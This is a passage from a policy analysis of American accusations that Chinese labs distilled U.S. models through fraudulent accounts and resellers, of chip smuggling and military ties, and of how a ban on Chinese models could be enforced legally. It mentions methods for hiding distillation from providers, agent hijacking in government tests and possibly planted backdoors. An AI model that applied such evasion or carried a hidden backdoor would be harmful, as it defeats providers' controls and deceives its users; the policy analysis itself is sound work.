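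Their objection refutes the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but Fable could still have played a smaller role. If MiniMax could redirect its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, a lab with a similar operation could have collected a lot of output from Fable in two weeks and used it in a final round of training. Kratsios's wording would cover even this limited use.

A more plausible accusation is that K3 benefited from older Claude and GPT models. Anthropic had reported millions of exchanges with Moonshot five months before K3 appeared, and the agencies date Moonshot's campaign to the middle of 2025. The timing therefore doesn't rule out this accusation, which, if true, would contradict Moonshot's denial just as much. But Moonshot may have used the exchanges Anthropic counted to train earlier Kimi models, and nobody has shown publicly which data it used for K3.

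People have also compared K3's answers with Claude's and found them alike. Lambert says a Chinese model sometimes even claims to be Claude because a model trained to predict Claude's text also learns the phrases that often appear in it. He takes this as a sign that developers have trained on Claude's reasoning. This evidence is suggestive, but the web now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a model could pick up some of Claude's habits there without its developer opening a Claude account.

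### Why it is hard to measure how much distillation helped

The three agencies say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. A count of exchanges can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much distillation contributed to the models' quality.

Lambert thinks distillation matters most when a developer trains a model on example answers, before reinforcement learning begins. The datasets used at that stage hold roughly a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look small by comparison and MiniMax's 13 million look very large, but one finished example can take many exchanges to produce. If an agent needs 50 exchanges to fix one bug (an invented but plausible figure), 13 million exchanges yield only 260,000 examples, before the developer discards the bad ones.

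Cost is another clue to how Chinese labs use American models. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) lists Fable's price as $50 per million tokens of output. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would therefore cost about $500,000, which Moonshot could easily afford, having raised $2 billion in May. Using Fable to grade answers during reinforcement learning would cost far more, because the model being trained makes many attempts at every task. For a million tasks with a hundred attempts each, the bill would be $50 million if Fable wrote a response of the same length to every attempt. This is one of Lambert's reasons for doubting that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as graders on a large scale. He acknowledges that Anthropic caught DeepSeek and others doing something similar, but considers the numbers too small to have had much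 effect.

Lambert's other reasons come from experience with open models. Teaching a model from examples is only the start of a long process. If copying answers were enough, anyone could match K3 by training on its outputs, but nobody has. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Two leading open projects had trouble improving their results with stronger teachers, and a smaller model often worked better. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a field in which it is far behind, such as advanced physics problems.

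Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops open models, and he is not neutral about them. But even a Just Security article that supports sanctions partly agrees with him, saying that outsiders can't easily measure how much any one campaign improved a model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a better argument for concern. It argues that Chinese developers keep what they gain from distilling each generation of American models, and that these gains could compound once models help to build their successors. MiniMax says that its M2.7 model already assisted in its own training.

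Properly measuring how much the outputs of American models helped would require training the same model twice, with and without them, and comparing the two versions. Only the developers have the data to do this, and they would gain nothing by publishing the results.

The agencies say DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure is certainly incomplete, since it also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. But if collecting a million long answers from Fable costs about half a million dollars, the fees DeepSeek paid for access to older models may not have been large either. Distillation would have saved DeepSeek the research that went into the American models, but nobody can reliably estimate how much that saving was worth.

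### Theft, breach of contract or unauthorised access?

Heck calls covert distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", while China's commerce ministry says the American accusations have no legal basis. American law does not fully support either position.

Breach of contract is the easiest charge to support. Anthropic's terms prohibit what it says the three companies did, and the use of false accounts suggests they knew this. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and if a lab bought access from a reseller, the reseller may have accepted the terms instead. An American lab that won such a case would also struggle to collect damages in China.

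The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Just Security's article arguing for sanctions suggests that this law may fit better than a charge of trade secret theft, because the companies allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get past restrictions. But the Supreme Court has read the law narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken this law, since he was entitled to use the database. By that reasoning, a paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaches its contract with Anthropic but does not violate the Act. A company that Anthropic has shut out and that returns under a false name has a much weaker defence.

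The intelligence agencies conflate violating terms of use with unauthorized access. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* quotes them as saying that Chinese companies use several routes "to gain unauthorized access, consequently violating U.S. AI companies’ terms of use". Breaking a website's terms is legally different from breaking into a computer and doesn't prove that a break-in occurred.

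Theft in the legal sense is the hardest to show. A model's weights can be a trade secret because the labs keep them secret, but distillation uses the model's answers, which the labs sell to anyone who pays. Just Security's article calls it a novel question whether a large collection of answers could count as a trade secret when no single answer does. The labs would have a better claim to the reasoning they hide. Copyright helps them even less than trade secret law, because American law generally protects only what a person has created, and a model wrote the answers.

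Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, asked Congress in 2025 to make deliberate distillation a crime when it violates a provider's terms. His request suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a civil route instead. An American lab could take its complaint to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. That may not work for models, because a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical goods and not data sent over the internet. Weights that an American downloads from a website look much more like data.

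### The charge of hypocrisy

American labs trained their own models on books, articles and pictures without the creators' permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* discusses the advisory alongside the lawsuits the labs face over this. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one brought by authors. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not.

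This is a strong objection to the word "theft". A lab that says it may learn from a novelist without asking can't easily object on principle when someone learns from its model. The labs can answer that they read what was on the open web, whereas the Chinese companies lied about who they were to get past a ban. The pirated books weaken that answer somewhat. The labs can also say that distillation produces a direct competitor, but many authors and artists say the same about chatbots.

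Even if the hypocrisy charge is fair, what Anthropic did with pirated books has no bearing on whether MiniMax sent those 13 million requests. Nor does it affect the national security concern. If a distilled model ends up in a Chinese weapon, the danger to Americans is the same however the original model was trained.

China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of a double standard. Its spokesperson says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models for their own research and training, according to CSET's English translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The spokesperson names none, but Thinking Machines, an American lab, is one example. Fortune reports that it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, which it released the day before K3.

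The example shows that distillation is ordinary practice, but it isn't evidence that American companies do what Anthropic describes, because Moonshot gives away K2.5's weights and Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts. The ministry's position is also awkward because, as CSET observes, it flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

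### Evading the chip controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The most specific accusations of evasion concern DeepSeek. In April 2025 the House Select Committee said the company used "tens of thousands" of Nvidia chips, some of them restricted, according to The Washington Times (2025). Possession alone doesn't prove smuggling, because Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, in China until October 2023. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on the H800.

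In February 2026 a senior American official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. Nvidia introduced Blackwell after the export controls took effect, so DeepSeek can't have stockpiled the chips lawfully beforehand. But the official was unnamed, and the government has published no shipping record, photograph or invoice to support the claim.

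The evidence about DeepSeek V4 doesn't settle whether the company smuggled chips. Uren notes that DeepSeek answers users' queries with Huawei chips, but a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another. He also cites a Chinese technology blogger who reported that shortages of computing power and cash had kept V4 limited to text. If DeepSeek did smuggle chips, it apparently didn't get as many as it wanted.

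Chinese labs have also rented advanced chips from cloud companies in other countries and carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. Just Security's article on imposing costs counts both this and smuggling as circumvention. The two should be treated separately, because exploiting a gap in the rules defeats their purpose without necessarily breaking them. The House Select Committee on China made the same distinction in an April 2026 investigation, which describes both legal and illegal means (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Washington can close such gaps, as it began to do with its November rules on remote access, but it would have a weak case for punishing a company that used one while it was open.

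### Work for the Chinese military

Of the six companies in the advisory, only Zhipu is on the Entity List because of a published finding of military ties. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through its AI research. This formal finding deserves more weight than an anonymous remark to a reporter, but the department needed only "reasonable cause to believe" it, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The published finding did not identify any project or contract, and Zhipu said at the time that the decision had no factual basis. The annex on Zhipu in the House Homeland Security Committee's November report makes a more specific accusation, which concerns one branch of the PLA, the Cyberspace Force.

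The case against DeepSeek is almost the reverse, with many documents but no formal finding. Besides the tenders that Reuters examined, researchers at the Jamestown Foundation have documented dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. In December 2025, members of Congress asked the Pentagon to designate DeepSeek as a Chinese military company. The contracts make it very likely that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models but, like the tenders, they don't show that DeepSeek helped. Better evidence would be a payment to DeepSeek, a contract it signed, or proof that its engineers had adapted a model for a military customer.

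Military researchers may also be distilling Western models themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds authors with ties to the PLA and the arms industry. Some of the papers describe ways to hide the distillation. This is good evidence for the fear that American models' abilities reach the Chinese military, but it is not evidence against DeepSeek or Moonshot. If military researchers can query Claude through a reseller, punishing the commercial labs would not stop them.

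The agencies accuse Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun of distillation, but being on that list does not show whether they work for the army.

### The accusations, company by company

| Company | Accusation | Source | Public evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Distillation | OpenAI, Anthropic, the three agencies | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, traced to particular researchers; records unpublished | No response on the advisory; Beijing denies it |
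| DeepSeek | Use of smuggled chips | An unnamed official; the House Select Committee on restricted chips | None published for the Blackwell claim | Says it trained V3 on H800 chips |
| DeepSeek | Military work | An unnamed official, Just Security | Dozens of PLA contracts for systems using its models, which don't establish its own involvement | Possible defence: anyone can download the weights |
| Moonshot | Distillation of older Claude and GPT models | Anthropic, the three agencies | Over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, matched to senior staff; records unpublished | No response on the advisory |
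| Moonshot | Distillation of Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Kratsios, the three agencies | None published; the timing makes a large effect unlikely | Denies it |
| MiniMax | Distillation | Anthropic, the three agencies | Over 13 million exchanges with Claude, matched to its product plans; records unpublished | No response on the advisory |
| Alibaba | Distillation | Anthropic, the three agencies | A list of the models it allegedly used; records unpublished | No response on the advisory |
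| StepFun | Distillation | The three agencies | A description of its methods and targets | No response on the advisory |
| Zhipu | Distillation | The three agencies | A description of its targets | No response on the advisory |
| Zhipu | Military work | The Commerce Department, the House committees | A formal finding that identifies no project | Said the finding had no factual basis |

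## How would a ban on Chinese models work, and could it be enforced?

A ban on Chinese models as a class would not require the government to prove anything about a particular company. This matters because the evidence against individual Chinese developers is uneven, and some of it is secret. Congress could pass a law, the Commerce Department could write a rule for the whole category, or the president could declare an emergency and issue an order. None of them had done so by late November 2026.

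The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company, so it would not produce a ban on Chinese models. Officials suggested export controls anyway in July 2026, and Just Security calls it a "puzzling idea" to use them on what American companies buy.

### An act of Congress: the Hawley bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill for a complete ban on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit importing AI technology and intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after enactment. The ban would apply without any agency having to find that a model was dangerous. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write the detailed regulations. The bill would also ban exports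 of AI technology to China, joint research with Chinese companies and universities, and investment in some Chinese AI companies.

Anyone who wilfully broke the import ban would face the criminal penalties in export-control law, of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty under that law is the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, before adjustment for inflation. A company that broke the research ban could owe up to $100 million and would lose its federal contracts, grants and licences.

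The definitions are the bill's main weakness. It covers any technology that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, including hard drives and circuit boards made for AI systems. Its definition of AI includes any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", so it covers spreadsheets as well as models like Kimi. Yet the bill doesn't mention derived models or copies already in the country. It forbids importing a model but doesn't mention running one. A company that downloaded Qwen on day 179 could apparently keep using it, but downloading the same file on day 181 would be illegal.

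The bill doesn't define importation either. A court could follow *ClearCorrect* and rule that importation doesn't include downloads. But it might read this bill more broadly, because the bill names software and intellectual property, which often arrive without a physical package.

The bill's research provisions might affect engineers who never run a Chinese model. They would bar Americans from transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly from China, with no exception for published papers, so downloading Moonshot's technical report could arguably be a violation. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) warned that the bill could stifle American innovation and weaken the country's technical lead.

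*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the senator's announcement, presents the bill as a response to DeepSeek. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day he introduced it, and LegiList, a bill tracker, shows no action since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### A Commerce Department rule for a whole category

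The Commerce Department can already ban a category of technology without a new law, under its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS). The rules rest on an executive order that President Trump issued in 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). To impose a ban, the commerce secretary must consult other agencies and find that a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction designed, developed, made or supplied the technology. The secretary must also find that transactions in it pose an undue risk to American networks or infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security.

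The closest precedent is the connected-vehicle rule of January 2025, which bans certain Chinese and Russian software and communications hardware from passenger cars sold in the United States. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department defined a category of technology and prohibited any of it that companies subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied. The department had used the same powers in 2024 against a single company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. The software ban begins with cars of model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Carmakers and importers must declare that they comply, so they do much of the investigating themselves by asking their suppliers where the software came from.

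An AI version could forbid American companies to host Chinese models or to pass customers' requests to Chinese APIs. A former State Department official proposes this in Just Security and wants to use government test results to determine which models, developers and uses the rule covers. That would help the rule survive a lawsuit, but a model that passed would stay legal, so the rule would no longer be a ban on Chinese models as such. The official predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That prediction is too sweeping, at least for hijacking, because none of the public attacks in CAISI's test hijacked GLM-5.2.

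The vehicle rule has two exemptions that companies using open weights would want. The first covers open-source software whose complete source code anyone can read and modify, unless a company has changed it privately without sharing the result. Weights would not qualify as source code, because people can't read them. The second covers older software that no Chinese or Russian company has maintained or altered since a cut-off date in March 2026. A company with an old copy of Qwen on its own servers could fairly argue that the copy resembles this older software, since Alibaba can no longer change it.

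### An emergency order by the president

The president could act faster by using IEEPA directly. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad and declare a national emergency over it. The president must also report to Congress immediately and then every six months, but doesn't need a vote. The president may then prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The act lists "holding" and "use" as well as "importation", so an order could cover a copy of a model already on an American server, which the Hawley bill apparently would not.

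The government may struggle to show a foreign interest in a free download. Alibaba may own the copyright in Qwen's weights, if weights can be copyrighted, but it does nothing and earns nothing when Airbnb runs a copy. The government would have an easier case against Moonshot's Kimi K3 because of its licence. Just Security reports that any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a "separate agreement" with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The government could prohibit that agreement.

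The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a cloud company signed a $50 million contract to host a banned model, it could owe $100 million. A startup that paid Moonshot $8,100 for a month of Kimi could owe $250,000, since that is more than twice its bill. The government can collect a civil penalty without proving intent, though it must prove intent for a criminal one. A breach of an ICTS rule carries the same penalties.

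| | Act of Congress (Hawley bill) | ICTS rule | Emergency order under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress, with the president's signature | The commerce secretary | The president |
| What they must find | Nothing about any particular model | A link to a foreign adversary, and an undue or unacceptable risk | An unusual and extraordinary foreign threat |
| What it could forbid | Imports, joint research, some investment | Hosting, API traffic, sale of covered products | Imports, payments, holding and use |
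| Civil penalty | $300,000 or twice the transaction | $250,000 or twice the transaction | $250,000 or twice the transaction |
| Criminal penalty, if wilful | Up to 20 years and $1 million | Up to 20 years and $1 million | Up to 20 years and $1 million |

### Are model weights "informational materials"?

IEEPA does not authorize the president to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials", whatever their format and whether or not they are sold. The act gives publications, films, tapes and CD-ROMs as examples, but the list is not exhaustive. The exemption also limits the ICTS rules, because they rest on the same act.

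The argument that the exemption covers weights is based on that wording. A weights file is a published set of numbers, and a CD-ROM can hold software as easily as an encyclopedia. The exemption does not protect certain items under export controls, but that exception applies only to exports, so the government could not use it to keep a file out of the country.

The argument against exempting weights as informational materials is that people run them rather than read them. Treasury's definition of the term, reproduced by FindLaw, follows Congress's list and does not name software. The Justice Department's rule on transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries contains the same exemption, but eCFR's *Information or informational materials* shows that the exemption there covers only expressive material and leaves out technical or functional data. Government lawyers would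 presumably argue that weights are functional too, and so not exempt. But since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

The nearest precedents come from the first attempt to ban TikTok, in 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against the app. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban, partly because it would have stopped Americans from exchanging videos and other informational materials with people abroad. The government dropped its appeals after President Biden withdrew the order, so no higher court ruled on the issue.

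DeepSeek could cite those decisions, since its app also sends text across the border. But Treasury has long held that the exemption protects only works that already exist at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. On that reading, a finished weights file would be better protected from an emergency order than DeepSeek's app, even though the app is the greater risk to privacy.

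Congress could avoid the whole problem by passing a law that does not depend on IEEPA. It did exactly that with TikTok in 2024.

### What the tariff ruling changed

In February 2026, the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* narrowed IEEPA but left the power to ban largely intact. Trump had used the act to impose tariffs, and the Court held six to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. As examples of what the act does allow, the Court gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, and it cited a 2001 order against diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. The president could therefore still try to use IEEPA to forbid Americans to buy Kimi's tokens, though not to put a tariff on them.

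Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the president needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. The other three thought the doctrine unnecessary. Opponents of an AI ban would surely invoke it, but they would have a harder time than the importers did, because IEEPA contains the word "prohibit" and presidents have used the law for prohibitions for decades. However, the Court declined to define the limits of the power over imports, and nobody has tested whether that power extends to a free file on someone's own computer.

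### Free speech and the later TikTok case

Every kind of ban would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Moonshot probably could not invoke the amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American users, hosts or developers would have to bring the challenge.

American courts began treating source code as speech during the encryption disputes of the 1990s, because programmers read code to learn from one another. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they classify a restriction on open release or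 API access as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it is published, which courts seldom allow. Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models have a good claim to be pure speech because of what they are made from. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open.

Readers' rights may matter more than publishers' rights. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. The Supreme Court applied that principle in 1965, when it struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A student who wants to compare Kimi's account of Chinese history with an American model's has a similar interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment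 Problem* counters that a model's output is not really a message from one person to another, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. Either way, a company that uses Qwen to sort refund requests has a much weaker claim than the student.

In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 2024 law, which required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or lose its American distribution. The Court assumed without deciding that the law affected free speech. It found that keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users was an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and that the law did not burden much more speech than it needed to.

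That ruling is a strong precedent for a law against DeepSeek's app, which also sends Americans' data to China. It offers little guidance on a Chinese model that runs on an American server and sends no data back. The Court based its decision on the government's concern about data collection, not its concern that China might covertly manipulate what TikTok's users saw. If Congress justified a ban by citing censorship in Chinese models, the ban would be a restriction based on content, which courts judge far more strictly. Government lawyers would therefore do better to cite the risks of hijacked agents and insecure code, even though political slant is the flaw most closely tied to a model's Chinese origin. TikTok's owner could also keep the app in the country by selling it, but Moonshot has no equivalent option for weights it has already given away.

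### What a ban would do to each route

A ban would work best against the developers' own apps and APIs. The government could order Apple and Google to remove the apps from their American stores and tell banks not to process payments to the developers. A determined user could still reach DeepSeek's website by disguising their location, but few American businesses would build a product on a service they could not lawfully pay for.

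Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google would also obey, because they have compliance departments, many federal contracts and enough revenue to pay large penalties. They publish catalogues of the models they offer, so an inspector could check much of their compliance quickly. The ban would be harder to enforce against a customer who rents an empty server and loads Qwen onto it, because cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run. A rule could require them to look, but they would then have to search every customer's private workloads.

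A ban would mostly rely on companies that run the weights on their own machines to comply voluntarily. A large company probably would, since any engineer who left on bad terms could report it. An individual with a model on a laptop would have almost no risk of being caught. A small model with eight billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about four gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, and the police would need a warrant to look for it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is right about private copies, but a ban would be much easier to enforce against commercial services.

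Closed models are far easier to control than open-weight ones. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so on 12 June 2026 it switched both models off for everyone, worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar letter to Moonshot could not shut off Kimi K3, because Moonshot doesn't control the copies. Khawam argues that export controls on open weights can work only at the right chokepoints. For a ban on imports, these would be the app stores, the banks and the American cloud companies.

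The government has accepted this limit before. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the rule did not control published open weights.

The effect of a ban on an American product built on a model derived from a Chinese one would depend on whether the maker had disclosed the original model. If the ban covered Composer 2, Anysphere could not avoid it by staying silent, because customers and regulators already know that the product is based on a Moonshot model. A less prominent company might try to escape the ban by not disclosing its base model.

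### Copies that already exist

A ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it could prohibit their use from a set date. Companies would need time to comply. DoorDash's estimate that replacing its most deeply embedded model would take up to six months suggests a minimum compliance period.

A gentler ban, modeled on the vehicle rule, would let companies keep the model versions they already have but forbid newer ones. Complying would cost little, and the exempt models would lose much of their commercial value within a year or two as better ones appeared. Any flaws in those models would remain, including a backdoor if a developer had planted one.

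Copies on foreign sites are a bigger gap in enforcement. The government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models, but Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, and anyone can pass the files on through file-sharing networks. The United States has no national firewall to block them. Investigators can recognise an exact copy from its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Users also routinely compress models to fit smaller computers, which alters nearly every number in the file.

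### When does a derived model stop being Chinese?

The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Neither the Hawley bill nor the vehicle rule settles these cases.

Suppose a Korean lab trains Alibaba's Qwen further on Korean text and publishes the result. A developer in Texas combines that model with another by averaging their weights. The email startup from earlier sections then trains the combined model on its own customer replies. Alibaba took no part in any of these steps and may not know that the final model exists.

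A rule based on ancestry would ban the startup's model because it descends from Qwen. This is the strictest and most consistent approach, but the ban would also apply to every later version of the model, however many there were. The startup would also need a truthful record of the model's ancestry from the Korean lab and the Texan developer, neither of whom has to keep one.

A rule could instead depend on how much of the model is Chinese. American export law treats goods this way, and a foreign product usually falls under American control if restricted American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. There is no comparable measure for weights. Further training can change almost every number in a model by a tiny amount, so the result is almost entirely new if one counts how many numbers changed, and almost entirely Qwen if one measures how much they changed. A cheaper and very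 common method leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, often less than 1 percent of the total. The two methods can produce models that behave alike, but a rule that counted changed weights would ban only the model made with the second.

The simplest rule to apply would ban a model only if a Chinese developer made the final version. It would also be the easiest to evade, because an American company could briefly train Kimi further and republish it under a new name. The rule would exempt Composer 2, one of the products that prompted the House investigation.

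None of these rules deals well with models trained on another model's answers. An ancestry rule based only on the original weights would allow DeepSeek's small Llama model, even though it picked up political effects on code from R1. It would also allow Thinking Machines' Inkling, which was trained on Kimi's output but contains none of its weights. Yet it would ban a Qwen model that had been thoroughly retrained and no longer showed any such political effects.

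If a company in Paris built on Qwen and sold access from servers in Frankfurt, American officials would also face a jurisdiction problem. The Hawley bill covers what is developed or produced in China, but the company would have done its own development in France. An ICTS rule requires a link to a foreign adversary, and the use of Qwen might count as one. IEEPA covers the property of any foreign national, but the president would have to explain how the company was part of a threat from China.

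American officials also could not inspect the company's training records without its cooperation. They could require its American customers to obtain a signed statement of origin from it. A false statement would be hard to detect if the company kept its weights private, though outsiders can sometimes recognise a base model from the way it divides text into tokens. A customer who believed a false statement could owe a civil penalty under IEEPA. The Commerce Department could prevent that by penalising only knowing violations, as the vehicle rule does.

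### The best case for a broad rule

Every Chinese developer answers to the same government. Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, lists several laws besides the 2017 intelligence law that could force developers to help Chinese intelligence and defence agencies. For example, rules from 2021 require a company that finds a security flaw to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours, almost certainly before it has fixed the flaw or told its customers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun must all obey, whatever their intentions. If the danger is what Beijing could order a developer to do, a clean record offers little reassurance, and investigating developers one by one would waste officials' time. Action against Moonshot alone might also just send its customers to Zhipu, another Chinese developer.

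The argument for acting early is at least as good. Harrell notes that a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 appears to include none in which Beijing clearly relied on a large Chinese technology company. Some details of those incidents remain secret, so the list can't prove that Beijing has never done so. He suggests that Beijing may hold back because Chinese companies would lose foreign customers if they were exposed, and that it may wait until their products are hard to remove. If he is right, a government that waited for proof of harm would act too late. The vehicle rule shows the advantage of moving early, since Chinese carmakers sold almost no cars in the United States when the Commerce Department wrote it. Chinese models already have many American users, but DoorDash says it could still switch most of its own uses to other models almost immediately.

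Businesses might also prefer a clear rule to the vague official guidance that Dean Ball predicted, because they can plan around a date and a definition.

This case is convincing for apps and APIs, because the developer still controls them and Beijing can give the developer orders at any time. It is much weaker for weights downloaded to an American machine, because nobody in China can alter them afterward. Harrell worries about software updates for a similar reason: he thinks the potential for harm is high when a company keeps control of its software after the sale.

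The government could limit a category rule to services run by Chinese companies. This would address a risk that all Chinese developers share, and if Congress enacted the rule, the TikTok ruling would support it. Officials would not have to decide when a derived model stops being Chinese. But Airbnb could keep its customised Qwen models and Anysphere could keep selling Composer 2, so the rule would do little about the dependence that worries the House committees.

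## What could the government do short of a ban?

The government can most easily restrict Chinese models on its own computers, and nearly all the rules now in force do only that. It could also set terms for its contractors and for the companies that run power grids and pipelines, require businesses to tell customers which models they use, or keep a model off the American market until it passes a safety test. Officials can warn companies away from Chinese models without a new law, though critics see such warnings as a ban imposed without a vote.

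### The government's own computers

Congress wrote its first rules into the defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. President Trump signed it in December 2025. One provision bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Another requires the Pentagon to remove certain foreign AI from its systems, including anything made by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and forbids contractors to use that AI on Pentagon work.

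*Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that the act also bars engineers in China and other adversarial countries from servicing the Pentagon's sensitive cloud systems. Microsoft had used such engineers for nearly a decade. By the same reasoning, a Chinese API, which the developer still controls, poses a greater risk to the Pentagon than model weights stored on its own server.

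The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was not yet law at the start of December 2026. By mid-October, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so members who want a wider rule on Chinese models can try again each time.

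The order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies rests on a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains the procedure. Anyone can report a risky supplier to a special council, which reviews public and secret information and recommends whether to exclude the supplier. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier normally gets 30 days to reply and can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The first order, issued in 2025 against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis, applied only to intelligence agencies.

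According to Bot Mutiny, DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the security research it cited concerned the company's iPhone app. The order doesn't mention the September advisory on distillation, so it is a security measure rather than a punishment for copying. It also covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency would have to guess whether that phrase includes the small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, or a tool that another company built on that model.

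Two pending bills would go further. S.765 would bar DeepSeek's application throughout the executive branch. The No Adversarial AI Act would have the same council publish a list of models made in adversary countries and update it at least every 180 days. Agencies could use a listed model only under exceptions such as research. States have taken both approaches. The early state orders named DeepSeek, while Georgia's SB 104 and Kansas's HB 2313 also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A rule that names one company is easier to justify with evidence, but it still allows employees to use other Chinese models, such as Kimi.

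The federal website that Reuters found using an Alibaba model searched proposed regulations, which are public documents. Little confidential information could leak beyond what visitors typed, and Alibaba would have received nothing if an American company ran the weights. The worst plausible harm was a poor or slanted answer about, say, a rule on Chinese imports. The No Adversarial AI Act would still remove the model because of its country of origin, which would spare the government some embarrassment but add little security. An inventory of the models each agency runs would be more useful, because agencies need to know which models they have before they can remove any.

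### Contractors and critical infrastructure

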